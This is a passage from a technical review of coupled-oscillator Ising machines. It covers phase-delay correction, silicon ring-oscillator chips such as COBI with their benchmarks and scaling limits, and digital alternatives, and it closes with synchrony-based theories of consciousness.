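Their remedy is to delay the signal between oscillators, which shifts the phase of the arriving wave. The right delay makes the main cosine term vanish. But a fixed delay shifts the higher harmonics by different amounts, so it usually leaves some of the unwanted effect. In theory, a delay that varies periodically can remove the rest, if its variation meets a separate condition for each harmonic.

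Cheng and colleagues tested fixed delays in simulations of nine oscillators on four graphs. For each of 27 delays, they ran all 512 combinations of two starting values per oscillator. The best, worst and average cuts were all highest around the predicted delay. The researchers used no second-harmonic injection and rounded the final phases to 0 or 180 degrees. The results support the correction to the coupling, but they do not show how a complete machine would perform.

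### Drives that mix two harmonics

Second-harmonic injection favours an oscillator's two phases equally, but adding a weak signal near the oscillator's own frequency (the first harmonic) makes one of them more likely. Shifting that signal by half a cycle favours the other phase. In the Ising energy, this corresponds to adding a term −Σ hᵢsᵢ, where hᵢ is the bias on variable sᵢ, independent of its neighbours. Many optimization problems need such terms.

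In *Deterministic control of the probabilistic phase dynamics in injection-locked spin-torque nano-oscillators*, Hakam, Chopin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a single magnetic tunnel junction, which oscillated at about 244 megahertz under a 488-megahertz drive. Heat caused its phase to jump between the two states about 240,000 times in half a second, or roughly once every 500 cycles, and it spent equal time in each. A weak signal at 244 megahertz raised the share of time spent in one state to 95 per cent, and reversing that signal's phase lowered it to 5 per cent.

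In *Adaptive Ising Machine Based on Phase Locking of an Auto-Oscillator*, Raimondo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) give a general theory of such mixed drives and apply it to simulated networks of about 100 spintronic oscillators. They compared three settings of the second harmonic on one max-cut problem and one problem similar to Max-3SAT, with 100 trials of each. Under a strong, constant signal, the phases held firmly but the network explored few answers. The best setting depended on the problem. A weak signal, which allowed frequent jumps, did best on max-cut, and raising the signal steadily from zero did best on the other problem.

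Digital circuitry, rather than a wire or spin wave, couples the oscillators in this design. It reads each oscillator's phase as +1 or −1, calculates the total influence of the others, and sets the first-harmonic signal accordingly. Raimondo and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid the limitations of direct phase coupling, but it means the oscillators affect one another only through a digital calculation.

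## Silicon oscillator chips and their results

Vanadium dioxide machines have solved problems using up to nine oscillators. Silicon chips have reached nearly two thousand, because the factories that make processors can build oscillators from the same transistors that processors use. Chris Kim's group at the University of Minnesota designed most of the chips described here. The group builds its oscillators from inverters, small circuits whose output is low when the input is high, and vice versa.

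### Rings of inverters

If an odd number of inverters form a loop, no steady set of voltages can satisfy all of them. A high voltage returns to its starting point as a low one, goes round again and returns high, so every point in the ring keeps switching. One full cycle takes two trips round the ring. With N inverters that each take a time t to respond, the frequency is

f = 1/(2Nt)

Ahmed, Chiu and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Compute Fabric Based on Coupled Ring Oscillators*, used seven-stage rings that ran at 118 megahertz. The period was 8.47 nanoseconds, and each stage took a fourteenth of that, about 0.6 nanoseconds. The team deliberately made the stages slow, which also made the rings more alike. One stage in each ring is a NAND gate that switches the ring on and off, because it inverts its input only while a control signal is on.

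Ahmed and colleagues coupled two rings by placing a pair of inverters between them, facing in opposite directions. Each inverter pushes the voltage in one ring towards the opposite of the voltage in the other. If ring B's voltage starts to fall slightly before ring A's rises, the inverter leading from A holds B up while A is still low, which delays B's fall. Once B has fallen, the inverter leading from B speeds up A's rise. The two events move closer together until one ring rises just as the other falls, which is antiphase. A connection that does not invert brings the rings into phase instead.

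These couplers must be weaker than the rings so they don't stop the oscillation, but Ahmed and colleagues found that noise overwhelmed very weak ones.

A flip-flop, a one-bit memory, reads the answer by recording whether one ring's voltage is high or low when another's rises. A sample taken while the voltage is switching can be wrong, so a later chip with 48 oscillators samples each ring eight times per cycle and takes a majority vote. This method gives a 0 or 1 for every oscillator, even one that has not locked, so the result is not evidence of synchronization. Ahmed and colleagues' chip provides better evidence because it can measure the phase difference itself by delaying one of the two signals in steps of 1/32 of a cycle.

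### Chips with mostly local links

Ahmed and colleagues' chip has 560 oscillators in a grid, each linked to up to six neighbours. Its 1,585 couplers can only be on or off. The repeating cell contains no circuit for second-harmonic injection, so any locking comes from mutual coupling. The oscillators and couplers take up about 15 per cent of the cell, and most of the rest is memory and readout circuitry.

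The team gave the chip 150 random max-cut problems at each of several sizes, ran each problem three times and compared the cuts with those from LocalSolver, a commercial program. The chip's cuts were at least 95 per cent as large as LocalSolver's on 36-node graphs and averaged 82 per cent as large on 468-node graphs.

That is a modest score. A random division cuts half the links on average, and no division of a complete grid can cut more than about two-thirds of them, so guessing would score about 75 per cent. The test graphs had links missing, which lowers the score for guessing, and the chip beat the best of a million random divisions. LocalSolver took 1 to 10 seconds and the chip took 200 nanoseconds, but LocalSolver found better cuts. A fairer test would measure how long LocalSolver takes to reach 82 per cent.

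In 100 runs on one graph, the cuts were similar in size, but the answers differed as much as unrelated answers would. Temperature also affected the results because it changes the noise. At −40 °C, with less noise, the average cut was smaller than at 25 °C, although the best cuts were about as common. At 90 °C, where noise was stronger relative to the coupling, results were consistently worse.

A 2022 chip from the same group has 1,968 oscillators. Each can couple to the eight around it at five levels of strength. The chip settles in fewer than 50 cycles and reaches up to 95 per cent accuracy on random problems. A short calculation afterwards corrects distortions in the raw readings by comparing the phases of adjacent oscillators.

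Another team's 1,440-oscillator chip adds longer links. Each oscillator has links to 11 nearby ones and four more that switches can route anywhere on the chip. A routed signal arrives up to a few nanoseconds late, a large part of a 10-nanosecond cycle. To compensate, the designers send the signal from an earlier stage of the ring and add an adjustable delay, so that it arrives in step with its source oscillator. This only partly works, since on 100 small problems the chip found the best cut every time with local links but only 52 times with routed links.

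One run on this chip takes 950 nanoseconds. The oscillators first interact for 200 nanoseconds, or about 20 cycles, without an injected signal. The second-harmonic signal then rises over 182 nanoseconds, and reading the phases takes the remaining 568. On the harder max-cut problems, the average cut was at least 94 per cent of the proven optimum. The designers tuned the coupling strength for each set of problems and chose whichever phase boundary between 0 and 1 gave the lowest energy, so an untuned chip would probably do somewhat worse.

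The couplers may cause part of the shortfall in such machines. Sreedhara and Roychowdhury, in *A Novel Oscillator Ising Machine Coupling Scheme for High-Quality Optimization*, report that oscillators coupled by resistors do not optimize as well as simulations of ideal ones, and propose a different coupler. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that real coupling often adds terms that the Ising equation lacks.

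### Why 59 oscillators can be worth more than 1,968

Other chips link every oscillator to every other. An early one, described in *Experimental Demonstration of a Reconfigurable Coupled Oscillator Platform* (2020), uses capacitors that a switch can connect or disconnect. The Minnesota group's 48-oscillator chip of 2023 allows 29 coupling strengths, from −14 to +14. Each oscillator consists of a horizontal ring and a vertical ring joined where they meet on the diagonal of a square grid. Any two oscillators therefore cross at two places, and the coupler at each crossing contributes a strength between −7 and +7. An extra oscillator serves as the reference for +1, and coupling to it supplies the bias terms in the Ising energy. The regular grid helps keep the couplers alike, because each coupler's effect depends on the exact layout of its wires, as *DROID* (2025) explains.

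COBI (coupled-oscillator-based Ising) extends this layout to 59 oscillators, plus two cells for second-harmonic injection and two for calibration. Its couplers use switching power only when two signals interact.

| Oscillators | Links from each | Coupling strengths | Power | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | Up to 6 | On or off | 23 mW | 200 ns |
| 1,968 | Up to 8 | 5 levels | 42 mW | 50 ns |
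| 1,440 | 11 local, 4 routable | 4 bits plus a sign | 460 mW | 950 ns |
| 48 | 47 | −14 to +14 | About 10 mW on sparse problems | 1.5 µs |
| 59 (COBI) | 58 | −14 to +14 | 8–10 mW | About 8 µs (estimate) |

The estimate for COBI assumes that it needs 40 cycles to settle, like the 48-oscillator chip. COBI's rings run at only about 5 megahertz.

The 1,968-oscillator chip has fewer than 8,000 links for its 1.9 million possible pairs, because each oscillator connects to at most eight neighbours. To represent a variable with ten links, the programmer has to use several adjacent oscillators, share the links among them and couple them strongly so that they stay in phase. According to *3SAT on an all-to-all-connected CMOS Ising solver chip* (Cılasun, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), six fully linked variables need 30 oscillators on a chip of this kind, and using several oscillators per variable makes answers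 worse.

As a rule of thumb, N fully linked variables need about N² locally linked oscillators. The 1,968-oscillator chip could hold only about 44 such variables, and matching COBI would take about 3,500 oscillators. But for a map-like problem, in which each variable affects only a few neighbours, the 1,968-oscillator chip could hold many more variables than COBI.

### COBI's benchmark

COBI's designers published their results in *Nature Electronics* in 2025, comparing the chip with several software solvers and a quantum annealer. A quantum annealer uses superconducting circuits cooled almost to absolute zero to search for low Ising energies.

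Some of the test problems involved finding a maximum independent set, the largest group of nodes with no links between them. Sapatnekar (2025), in *Towards Designing and Deploying Ising Machines*, lists graphs of 39 and 51 nodes that can be drawn without crossing links, and one type of 51-node graph that cannot. The other test problems were satisfiability problems with 10 and 11 variables, in which every clause has to be satisfied.

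A single run may miss the best answer, so the relevant cost is the energy of one run multiplied by the number of runs needed. If a run succeeds with probability p, the number of runs that gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.01)/log(1 − p)

With p at 10 per cent, for example, the machine needs 44 runs.

COBI used up to 100 times less energy per solution than the software and up to 100,000 times less than the annealer, according to the University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests*. The university attributes the annealer's high energy use to cooling. This could explain the whole gap, based on Sapatnekar's power figures of 25,000 watts for the annealer and 0.010 watts for COBI, a ratio of 2.5 million.

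Energy is power multiplied by time, so with these power figures an energy ratio of 100,000 would mean the annealer finished about 25 times sooner. But the project's leader, Ulya Karpuzcu, says that COBI saved energy without giving up speed, so the benchmark may have assumed a lower power for the annealer. Either way, the result is weak evidence about whether coupled phases search better than quantum circuits. The annealer must also keep its refrigerator running however small the problem is, so its energy use looks especially bad on small problems.

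The cooling issue doesn't affect the comparison with software, but the problems were still tiny. A problem with eleven true-or-false variables, for example, has only 2,048 possible assignments. The designers also have a commercial interest in the technology. William Moy, who worked on the chip, co-founded a company called COBI, according to Activate, an organization that supports science entrepreneurs.

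### Better software and the cost of moving data

Cılasun and colleagues' study of the 48-oscillator chip shows how much the choice of software matters. They used satisfiability problems with 20 variables and 91 clauses. Even their best formulation needed 111 oscillators, so a computer split each problem into pieces and sent them to the chip one at a time. On five problems, the chip needed an average of 91.8 rounds to satisfy every clause, while a program solving the same pieces needed 79.

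The team then estimated how long an improved chip would take. Each round would include 100 runs, with 12 microseconds to load the piece, 154 for the oscillators to settle and 6 to read the answers. The estimate assumes much faster data transfer than the real chip had, and leaves out the time needed to split the problem into pieces.

| Solver | Time per problem | Energy per problem |
|---|---|---|
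| Tabu search on a processor | 1.6–7.1 seconds | Over 100 joules |
| Improved chip (projected) | 4–28 milliseconds | 0.04–0.28 millijoules |
| WalkSAT on a processor | 2.3–2.5 milliseconds | About 200 millijoules |

The study's headline 250-fold speedup is relative to Tabu search, a general method that changes an answer step by step and avoids recent moves. WalkSAT, a program designed for satisfiability problems, was faster than even the improved chip would be. The improved chip would still use at least 700 times less energy than WalkSAT, but this counts only the chip's 10 milliwatts. A small host computer that splits the problems and checks the answers would typically use several watts, which could cancel much of the saving.

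Data transfer also takes up a large share of the time. Zeng, Ramprasath and colleagues (2025), in *Influence maximization under the linear threshold model on a CMOS Ising solver*, used a newer, 46-oscillator COBI chip on a card that plugs into a computer. The core took 164 microseconds per problem, but the whole operation took about 400. On the test system for the 1,440-oscillator chip, the connection carried at most 12 megabits per second. Sending out one set of phases, at four bits per oscillator, would take about half a millisecond, or 500 times as long as the run.

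Low power is therefore a stronger reason to use these chips than speed. They would be most useful in devices that have to solve many small problems on little power, provided the surrounding circuits are also efficient.

### Applications

Zeng, Ramprasath and colleagues used the card to choose a few people in a social network who would spread a message furthest. They report that it solved more problems than some specialized programs, at a competitive speed and with far less energy.

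Summarizing a text by picking out its best sentences is another problem of this kind, with each sentence as a variable. A bias rewards relevance, and a coupling penalizes choosing two sentences that repeat each other. COBI accepts only whole-number strengths, so Zeng, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Extractive summarization on a CMOS Ising machine*, rounded the values up or down at random and repeatedly refined the result. They also split long articles into smaller problems.

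COBI produced summaries of competitive quality on a standard set of news articles. It was 3.1 to 4.3 times faster than testing every combination. It was about as fast as Tabu search but used roughly 300 times less energy. Testing every combination took only about four times as long as COBI, which suggests that the individual problems were small.

Oscillators may also be useful for generating images. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes an image generator based on coupled oscillators. The company simulated the oscillators on conventional hardware, so its results do not show what a physical network could do.

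### Results from 2026

A ring oscillator needs several inverters, each usually made of at least two transistors. In a *Science Advances* paper of March 2026, a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, used a single silicon transistor for each oscillator and for each coupler. The team reports that this design reduced the frequency differences between oscillators, and that the couplers provide several coupling strengths. The machine solved max-cut problems at room temperature.

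Some of the same researchers had earlier built oscillators from indium gallium arsenide, a less common semiconductor. In *BEOL‐Compatible 4F2 Oscillator Using Vertical InGaAs Biristor*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) coupled two oscillators, each based on a device that switches between two resistance states. Silicon oscillators are much easier to manufacture. In its announcement, KAIST describes the silicon design as suitable for mass production but gives no number of oscillators, solution time or energy, so the machine is hard to compare with COBI.

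The Minnesota group's latest measurements, from November 2026, cover two chips in which every pair of oscillators is linked. One chip has 66 oscillators available for problems and the other has 49. In *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 250 random problems on each chip, 100 times per problem, without the digital circuit that can improve the answers afterwards. They used the results to test a simulation in which the couplers' delays vary randomly by about 2 per cent.

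On one problem, the average simulated run reached 76 per cent of the energy that good software found. The 94 per cent for the 1,440-oscillator chip measures the size of a cut, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A random guess scores about zero on the energy scale but at least 50 per cent on the cut scale. The simulation supports the idea that a little noise helps. With 2 per cent variation, 81 per cent of runs beat the noiseless simulation, while 5 per cent variation made the average answer worse.

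Oscillator chips also compete with machines that solve the same problems in other ways. *A 2048-spin bulk acoustic wave Ising machine for number partitioning and Sudoku* (Åkerman, 2026) describes a machine that represents 2,048 fully linked variables as wave packets in a delay line. The machine finds a good cut in 341 milliseconds, with results comparable to those of simulated bifurcation, a strong software method. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Camsari, 2026) reports a digital machine with a million randomly flipping bits that handles both max-cut and satisfiability.

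An analogue chip can settle into its answer without oscillating. *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation* (2026) describes a design that stores each variable as the voltage on a capacitor. In December 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University reported another chip of this kind in *Science*, with 96 variables and adjustable resistors as couplings. GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) notes that the fastest reported result, one microsecond, came from a simulation of a larger circuit. If such designs prove cheaper or more accurate, engineers could build good Ising machines without physical synchrony.

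## What limits the size of oscillator networks

The size of an oscillator network can mean three things, which people often confuse: the number of oscillators that synchronize with one another, the number an operator can program individually by setting their couplings, and, most important to users, the number of variables in the largest problem that fits.

| Device | Oscillators | Couplings the operator can set | Fully linked variables that fit |
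|---|---|---|---|
| Spin Hall array | 105,000 | None | None |
| Silicon chip with local links | 1,968 | Fewer than 8,000 | About 44 (estimate) |
| COBI | 59 | 1,711 | 59 |

The spin Hall array has nearly 1,800 times as many oscillators as COBI but can't hold any problem. The size of the problem a machine can hold also depends on how many pairs of variables interact. According to *A virtually connected probabilistic computer as a solver* (2026), a quantum annealer with about 2,000 elements can hold about 275 variables if only 1 per cent of the pairs interact, and 60 if all of them do.

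### Wiring

A fully connected network of N oscillators needs N(N − 1)/2 couplers, one for each pair. That makes 990 couplers for 45 oscillators, 1,711 for 59 and 499,500 for 1,000. If couplers fill most of a chip, a chip with four times the area holds only about twice as many oscillators.

Sparse wiring avoids this growth. In a grid where each oscillator has eight neighbours, four couplers per oscillator are enough at any size, because each coupler serves two oscillators. Efe, Cılasun and colleagues (2024), in *HETRI*, compare two chips made with the same manufacturing process. One fits 48 fully linked oscillators into 1.8 square millimetres, and the other fits 1,968 locally linked ones into 2.1. The advantage of sparse wiring is clear, although the chips also differ in their circuits and coupling precision.

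A variable that needs more links than one oscillator has takes up extra oscillators. Suppose each oscillator has six links and a variable has to interact with 14 others. The programmer can represent the variable with a chain of three oscillators. The chain has 18 link ends, and its two internal links use four of them, leaving the required 14. A strong positive coupling inside the chain keeps the three oscillators in phase, so they act as one variable.

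In a fully linked problem with 65 variables, each variable needs 64 links. If each element has six links, counting links gives a chain of 16 elements per variable. In practice the chains are about twice as long, because links join only nearby elements and every chain has to run past every other chain somewhere on the chip. Efe and colleagues report that about 65 such variables fill a machine with 2,000 six-link elements, or over 30 per variable. Newer annealers have more links per element, but *Linearizing Binary Optimization Problems Using Variable Posets for Ising Machines* (2023) still gives only 180 variables for 5,640 elements and 232 for 7,440.

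Chains also make the search worse. According to Efe and colleagues, strong coupling inside a chain slows the network down, and long chains are more likely to break into parts with different values. Finding a good arrangement of chains is itself a hard optimization problem. *Snowball* (2026) notes that some problems don't fit on a machine because of its layout, even when it has enough elements.

A compromise is to build small, fully linked groups with a few links between them. One 600-oscillator chip does this, but each group quickly locks into a pattern that the weak links between groups cannot change. Efe and colleagues instead propose putting separate networks with different wiring on one chip and sending each problem to the network that suits it best. In their digital emulation, this design finished sets of problems 2.6 times as fast on average as the best design with a single type of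 wiring.

Connections can also be separated by frequency instead of each having its own wire. *Technical Review of spin-based computing* (Kurebayashi, Finocchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a spintronic network in which each connection responds only to signals near its own frequency, so many connections can share a line. For mutually coupled oscillators, as in Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich's shared medium, the required range of frequencies then grows with the square of the number of oscillators, as the number of wires otherwise would.

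### Differences between oscillators

Two oscillators lock only if the difference between their natural frequencies is less than 2K, where K is the coupling strength. In a larger network, the condition depends on the wiring.

If each oscillator in a chain is linked only to its neighbours, the chain locks only when every oscillator runs at the average frequency. The slow oscillators must hold back the fast ones through the links between them, so each link has to offset the total excess frequency of the oscillators on one side of it. If four oscillators have natural frequencies of 1, 1, −1 and −1 relative to the average, the middle link has to offset 2, and the chain locks only if the coupling strength K is greater than 2. If the same oscillators are rearranged as 1, −1, 1, −1, a K of just over 1 is enough.

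When the frequencies are random, these totals grow like the distance covered in a random walk. *Vortices and the entrainment transition in the 2D Kuramoto model* (2010) shows that the coupling K needed to lock a chain of N oscillators is proportional to the square root of N. A chain of 100 needs a K of roughly nine times the typical frequency deviation, and a chain of 10,000 needs roughly 90 times.

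Grids synchronize more easily than chains, but size still limits them. Hong, Park and Choi, in *Collective synchronization in spatially extended systems of coupled oscillators with random frequencies*, conclude that an infinite flat grid with local links cannot settle on one frequency. A three-dimensional grid can, but its phases remain disordered. A real chip is finite, so strong enough coupling can lock its oscillators together.

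Spin Hall devices show signs of both effects. *Robust mutual synchronization in long spin Hall nano-oscillator chains* reports that chains of more than 21 oscillators tend to split into separately synchronized sections. Kumar and colleagues describe early square arrays of up to 100 oscillators in which the signal kept narrowing as the arrays grew, a sign of a shared frequency. But beyond about 25 oscillators, the signal's peak height no longer grew as expected, because the phases at opposite ends of the array had moved apart. The oscillators in an array can therefore share a frequency while their phases are too disordered to encode an answer.

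Locking is much easier when every oscillator is connected to every other, because each responds to the whole population and the coupling only has to control the oscillators with the most extreme natural frequencies. *Partially phase-locked solutions to the Kuramoto model* (2020) points out that if natural frequencies have no upper limit, as in a bell curve, complete locking at a fixed coupling strength becomes less likely as the number of oscillators grows. The effect is mild, since the fastest of 100 oscillators is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the fastest of a million about 4.9. Designers therefore have to choose between sparse wiring, which makes frequency differences more harmful, and full wiring, which needs far more couplers.

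Measured differences between oscillators can be large enough to hinder locking even in a pair. Pergament and colleagues' two vanadium dioxide oscillators, whose frequencies differed by about 4 per cent, needed a coupling capacitor of at least 2.5 nanofarads to lock. Maher and colleagues show a less well-matched pair that did not lock through a 0.33-nanofarad capacitor. When they used a resistor instead, weak coupling locked the pair out of phase, although a resistor normally locks oscillators in phase. Stronger coupling began to stop the oscillation, so increasing the coupling does not always overcome a mismatch.

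Calibration works better. *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-based Ising Chips* (Yin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a silicon chip that uses stored settings to adjust each oscillator's frequency. The chip worked stably from −40 to 80 °C and from 0.7 to 1.1 volts. The type of oscillator also matters. In Sica and Taskin's simulations, a 10 per cent change in supply voltage reduced a ring-oscillator machine's accuracy to 75.7 per cent, while a machine with a different kind of oscillator kept 96 per cent.

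Second-harmonic injection prevents frequency differences from adding up across a network, because each oscillator only has to match the injected signal. However, the injected signal then sets the common frequency instead of the oscillators.

### Phase noise

Phase noise is the random wandering of a single oscillator's phase, so matching the oscillators does not remove it. Litvinenko, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Phase noise analysis and control of VO2-based relaxation type oscillators*, traced most of it in a vanadium dioxide device to the moment just before the device turns metallic. The capacitor's voltage is then creeping towards the threshold, and a small random change in voltage can make the device switch early or late. The timing error is roughly

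δt = δV/(dV/dt)

where δV is the voltage noise and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is rising. With a millivolt of noise, the error is 10 nanoseconds if the voltage rises by a millivolt every 10 nanoseconds, and 100 nanoseconds if it rises a tenth as fast.

A lower supply voltage makes the approach slower. The spread in cycle length was 9.8 nanoseconds at 3.4 volts, 50.7 at 2.0 volts and 280.2 at 1.81 volts. At the lowest voltage, some cycles lasted much longer than the rest because the device did not trigger until an unusually large fluctuation occurred.

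An injected signal at twice the oscillator's frequency steadied the phase. A sine wave needed an amplitude of about 40 millivolts to lock the device, while a square wave partially locked it at 25 millivolts. The square wave's sharp edges push the voltage quickly past the threshold, so noise has less time to act. Litvinenko and colleagues also found that a strong square wave made the oscillator respond faster, which could shorten a computation.

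Noise becomes a bigger problem as a network grows, because a single phase slip can change a bit of the answer. The magnetic tunnel junction that Hakam and colleagues tested jumped between its two phases about once every 500 cycles. In a machine with a thousand such devices and nothing else to hold their phases, about two would flip every cycle. Some noise helps the search, so it needs to be low mainly at the end of a run. A group with a single shared rhythm, by contrast, becomes steadier as it grows.

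### Heat, delay, precision and read-out

Heat gradients do more harm than random frequency differences because they put all the fast oscillators on one side. Suppose frequency rises evenly along a chain of 100 oscillators, by 1 per cent from one end to the other. The middle link then has to offset deviations that add up to 12.5 per cent of the frequency. If the same oscillators were in random order, the link with the most to offset would typically face only about 2.5 per cent. Heat can also couple neighbouring devices that should be independent, as it does in vanadium dioxide.

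Cheng and colleagues found that the right signal delay can correct the coupling between oscillators. Other delays can disrupt the coupling. For example, a delay of half a cycle reverses the main part of it, which pushes oscillators out of phase when they should be in phase. Since no signal travels faster than light, delay limits the size of a fast network. At 26 gigahertz, light travels just over a millimetre in a tenth of a cycle. At COBI's 5 megahertz, it travels 6 metres. Signals in a chip's wires are slower than light, but at this frequency the delay across a chip is still tiny compared with the cycle. Larger networks may therefore need slower oscillators.

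Couplings also have to be accurate. *Analog Errors in Ising Machines* (2018) finds that if coupling errors stay the same size, the chance of finding the best answer falls exponentially as the problem grows. To prevent this, the errors have to shrink as a power of the problem size.

More precise couplings take up more space and make other problems worse. *Electronic Ising Machine* (Bowring, Anderdson and Tiffany, 2025) describes a circuit board with 8 oscillators and 28 adjustable resistors, each with 257 settings. Stray capacitance on the board sometimes prevented the oscillators from starting, so the builders had to solder on extra resistors. Each coupling on Yin and colleagues' chip has only 15 possible values, from −7 to +7.

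Read-out is less of an obstacle, because the number of phases grows only in proportion to N. Wang and colleagues' newest chips need only seven samples of each oscillator. Loading the problem is harder, because a thousand fully linked oscillators with four-bit couplings would need about two million bits. Sending those bits through the 16-bit connection that Yin and colleagues use would take 0.8 milliseconds, about ten times as long as one run of their chip.

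### A digital network of 506 oscillators

Designers can avoid building every coupler by calculating the couplings one after another. In *Overcoming quadratic hardware scaling for a fully connected digital oscillatory neural network*, Haverkort and Todri-Sanial (2026) did this on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable digital circuits.

Each oscillator is a loop of 16 one-bit memory cells, half holding 1 and half holding 0. The bits move one place with each clock tick, so each cell produces a square wave. Reading from a different cell shifts the wave's phase in steps of 22.5 degrees. For each oscillator, a circuit adds up the other oscillators' outputs, weighted by the couplings, and shifts the oscillator's phase to match the sign of the total.

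In an older version of this design, each of the N oscillators had about N adders working at once, so the network needed about N² adders. The new version gives each oscillator a single adder, which handles its connections in turn. This increased the number of oscillators that fit on the same FPGA from 48 to 506. General-purpose logic now grows roughly as N^1.2 instead of N^2.1. Memory still grows quadratically, because the 506-oscillator network stores 506² (256,036) couplings, but memory takes up much less space than adders.

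This design is slower because the adders have to work through all the connections before each phase update. The oscillation frequency fell from 625 to 6.1 kilohertz, and the energy per cycle rose from 0.43 to 39.7 microjoules. The larger network recalled every 22 × 22 pixel test image from a copy with a quarter of the pixels wrong, taking an average of 25.5 cycles, or about 4 milliseconds. It was not designed for optimization, which would need a different rule for updating the phases.

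Haverkort and Todri-Sanial's method also gives up physical coupling. One clock drives all the loops, and each phase is a stored four-bit number that changes through arithmetic.

### Splitting a problem between processors

Another remedy is to keep the physical oscillators and split the problem into smaller parts. Each network on Yin and colleagues' chip has 45 oscillators, each linked to all the others, and uses 24 milliwatts. A run takes 77.5 microseconds, including programming and read-out.

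To solve a larger problem, a digital controller repeats these steps:

1. It picks 45 connected variables, spreading out from a chosen starting point.
2. It holds all the other variables at their current values and turns their influence into biases. A chosen variable with a coupling of −3 to an outside variable at +1, for example, gets a bias of −3.
3. The oscillators solve this small problem.
4. The controller stores the new values and picks another group.

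An ordinary processor prepares data too slowly for the chip. On a problem with 300 variables, it took 2.15 milliseconds to prepare each group, so the oscillators were idle more than 96 per cent of the time. Better organization of the data cut the preparation time to 0.2 milliseconds, which was still too slow. Extra processor threads barely helped, because most of the delay came from fetching couplings from memory. An FPGA beside the chip prepared each group in less than 0.045 milliseconds. With the FPGA, the whole system ran colouring and max-cut problems 10 to 47 times faster than with the improved processor program.

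The answers were slightly worse with the FPGA than with the processor. On three-colour problems, the chip found a valid colouring in an average of 71 per cent of attempts with the FPGA and 78 per cent with the processor. On max-cut, the average cut was 89.4 per cent of the best known with the FPGA and 93.9 per cent with the processor. The FPGA took its starting points from the chip's own answers, which were not random enough. When Yin and colleagues gave both controllers the same starting points, the gap disappeared for colouring and shrank to less than 2 percentage points for max-cut.

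This test compared two ways of splitting a problem, so it did not measure how much splitting itself reduces solution quality. Measuring that would require a similar chip large enough to hold the whole problem. With the processor, the success rate fell from 100 per cent on problems with 300 variables to 56 per cent on those with 750. Even when a problem fits on a single 45-oscillator network, the network finds the exact best answer about 60 per cent of the time.

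The system is also slower than good software on some small problems. It took between 0.8 and 53 milliseconds on ten satisfiability problems with 20 variables. In Cılasun and colleagues' earlier tests on problems of this size, WalkSAT took about 2.4 milliseconds, which would be faster than the chip on eight of the ten. But the chip and FPGA together draw about 0.2 watts, not counting the host computer, so a typical problem uses around 6 millijoules, compared with 200 for WalkSAT.

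Adding more networks does not speed up a single attempt much, because each group depends on the previous group's answers. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) warns that practical problems can have over a million variables, and that spreading these over chains and then splitting them can slow the search exponentially.

### The case for digital Ising machines

A digital machine can use one circuit for many couplings in turn, store each coupling exactly, and work despite small differences between its parts. Physically coupled oscillators are much less able to share circuits in this way, because each oscillator must receive the others' influence while its phase is still settling.

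Bowring and colleagues list a digital chip with 512 fully linked variables that uses 12 milliwatts, which is nearly nine times as many variables as COBI for only slightly more power. They also list a digital system of 81 units with local links and about 1.3 million variables in total. By contrast, they cite a projection that a machine like theirs would need around 200 oscillators to compete with a conventional computer.

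*A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* (Sundara Raman, John and Kulkarni, 2026) proposes using a processor's existing cache memory, with couplings of up to 32 bits. It reports speeds 36 to 300 times those of BRIM, an analogue design. BRIM stores its variables as voltages on capacitors, so the comparison is weak evidence about machines that use phases. The digital advantage is strongest for large problems and precise couplings.

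### Engineering limits and physical limits

Better engineering can probably deal with most differences in natural frequency, the extra noise of vanadium dioxide at low voltage, and slow controllers. Working chips already use calibration and dedicated control circuits. Coupling precision is a harder problem because the required precision keeps rising with problem size, so no single improvement is enough.

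The number of oscillators determines the number of pairs, and the length of the chains results from placing local links on a nearly flat chip. Stacking circuits in layers could shorten the chains without changing the number of pairs. The speed of light limits how large a network can be at a given frequency, and heat always causes some phase noise. Engineers can trade these limits against one another, for example by using slower oscillators in a larger network, but cannot remove them.

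Most of the limits apply to networks that have to solve arbitrary problems. If the only aim is a large group of mutually synchronized oscillators, each can have the same fixed links to its neighbours, and nobody has to set individual couplings or read individual phases. The spin Hall array reached 105,000 oscillators under these conditions.

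## What synchrony theories of consciousness require

The 105,000 oscillators of the largest spin Hall array share one rhythm. Whether this matters for consciousness depends on the role each theory gives to oscillation. A theory can treat oscillation as necessary, so that nothing is conscious without it, or as sufficient, so that anything with the right oscillation is conscious. It can also treat oscillation as only a sign of consciousness, as a warm bonnet is a sign that someone has just driven a car. In that case, making a machine oscillate would not make it conscious.

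### Binding and 40-hertz firing

Different parts of the brain's visual system respond to different features. One part responds mainly to motion, for example, and another to colour and shape, but someone watching a friend talk sees a single face. The binding problem is the question of how the brain joins these features. Lasting connections between neurons could bind familiar combinations, such as letters, but the features of a new object need a temporary link that forms quickly.

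Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, suggested that the link depends on timing. In their theory, attention first selects the most conspicuous place in the scene. Feedback, perhaps through the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain), then makes the neurons that respond to the object there fire spikes (brief electrical pulses) nearly in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second. These spikes activate short-term memory, and the person becomes aware of the object. Synchrony matters because spikes that reach a neuron together affect it more than the same number arriving at random times. The only information the oscillation adds is which features belong together.

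The main evidence came from cats. Two neurons 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex oscillated at about 50 hertz while bars of light moved past. Their firing was more closely correlated when one long bar crossed both neurons' fields of view than when two separate short bars did, as the binding idea predicts. But most of these cats were lightly anaesthetized, and nobody knew whether they were aware of the bars. Crick and Koch point out that alert cats have similar oscillations, so the anaesthetic did not create them. But since the oscillations occur in both states, they are weak evidence that such rhythms produce awareness.

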